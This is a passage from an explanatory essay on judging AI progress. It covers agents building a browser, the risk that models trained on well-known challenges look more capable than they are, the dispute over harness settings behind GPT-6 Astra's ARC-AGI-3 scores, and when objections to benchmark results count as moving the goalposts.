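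Seeing AI build a browser on its own could help distinguish these possibilities. If the independence that agents now show on large, easily checked programs was the main thing missing from AI research, Anthropic's pace should climb well beyond double during 2027. If a shortage of good ideas and computing power is holding research back, the pace should level off even as agents build larger programs. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident and had changed its mind several times during the study.

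### Why one success can mislead

In people, abilities tend to go together. Anyone who could write a browser alone in seven weeks could surely learn to prepare a price quote or plan a ward's shifts, so building one would be an excellent test of a job applicant. AI models can be good at one kind of work and poor at another. The same generation of models that rebuilt FFmpeg wrote research papers that the original authors rejected.

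An AI may pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* compares this with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around him. A test taker may also look stupid only because the procedure is unfamiliar.

AI companies also tend to train their models for well-known challenges. The Metaculus limit of ten SAT exams was an early attempt to deal with this, since a model's score is weaker evidence of general reasoning if it has practised on hundreds of exams. Building a browser has been a well-known challenge since January 2026, and an AI company could train its models on the public tests. The resulting agent might build an excellent browser but be no better than before at building a comparable, less famous program. One could check this by giving it a project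 of similar size with a newly written standard.

### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows how quickly AI can go from failing a test to solving it, and how little people may agree about the result. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, found that people can solve every game. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

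In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations, as OpenAI designed the model to do. Across levels of reasoning effort, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard harness and at least 96.7% in the other.

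OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026), which showed GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of a game. No leading model had got past the first level under official conditions. Other companies' models may gain just as much. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness, compared with 30.16% officially.

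Both of Astra's scores are useful, but for different purposes. The score from the better harness is a better guide to what AI can do at work, since employers let workers keep their notes. Comparing models requires using the same harness for all of them. After the launch, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW did too, as its *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a roughly eightfold rise.

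ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as humans do. The games have fixed rules and clear endings, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Building a browser has a related limitation as a test, because web standards settle most questions about what the finished program should do.

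### Moving the goalposts, or learning what a test measured

This understandably annoys people who expect AGI soon. For months, people cited a low score as evidence that AI lacked something important, then said the same test proved very little once the score was high. Much the same happened with chess, which many people thought would require general intelligence until a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

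People change their ideas of intelligence for good reasons as well as bad ones. Chess showed that a computer could win by searching through huge numbers of moves while being unable to do anything else. Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, told IEEE Spectrum that people admired factual knowledge more before encyclopedias and the internet made facts easy to find.

One way to tell the difference is to check when the objection first appeared. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it didn't invent that position to explain away Astra's score. It did wrongly expect that AI would need many more moves than people, even in games the AI solved. With OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer moves than the median player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize reported this openly and said Astra had matched human efficiency on the test.

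A good objection should also predict what AI will still fail at. If critics say that AI could build a browser only because it had tests to work with, they should expect agents to do badly on projects without tests. If agents then succeed on those projects and the critics give another reason to dismiss the result, they are probably moving the goalposts.

Finally, a critic who would count agents' failure to build a browser as evidence against AGI arriving soon must, to be consistent, count success as evidence for it. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2035 and thinks agents have an even chance of building a production-grade browser by 2029. If failure would lower their AGI estimate to 20%, success must raise it to 40%, because the two possible estimates have to average to the current 30%.

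Greenblatt pointed out before the project began that browsers have the advantage of being easy to check, so someone who now says SWB succeeded only for that reason is not necessarily making excuses. The low scores on LoLBench so far support this objection. If agents start completing most of that benchmark's tasks, people who have relied on the objection should raise their estimates for AGI.
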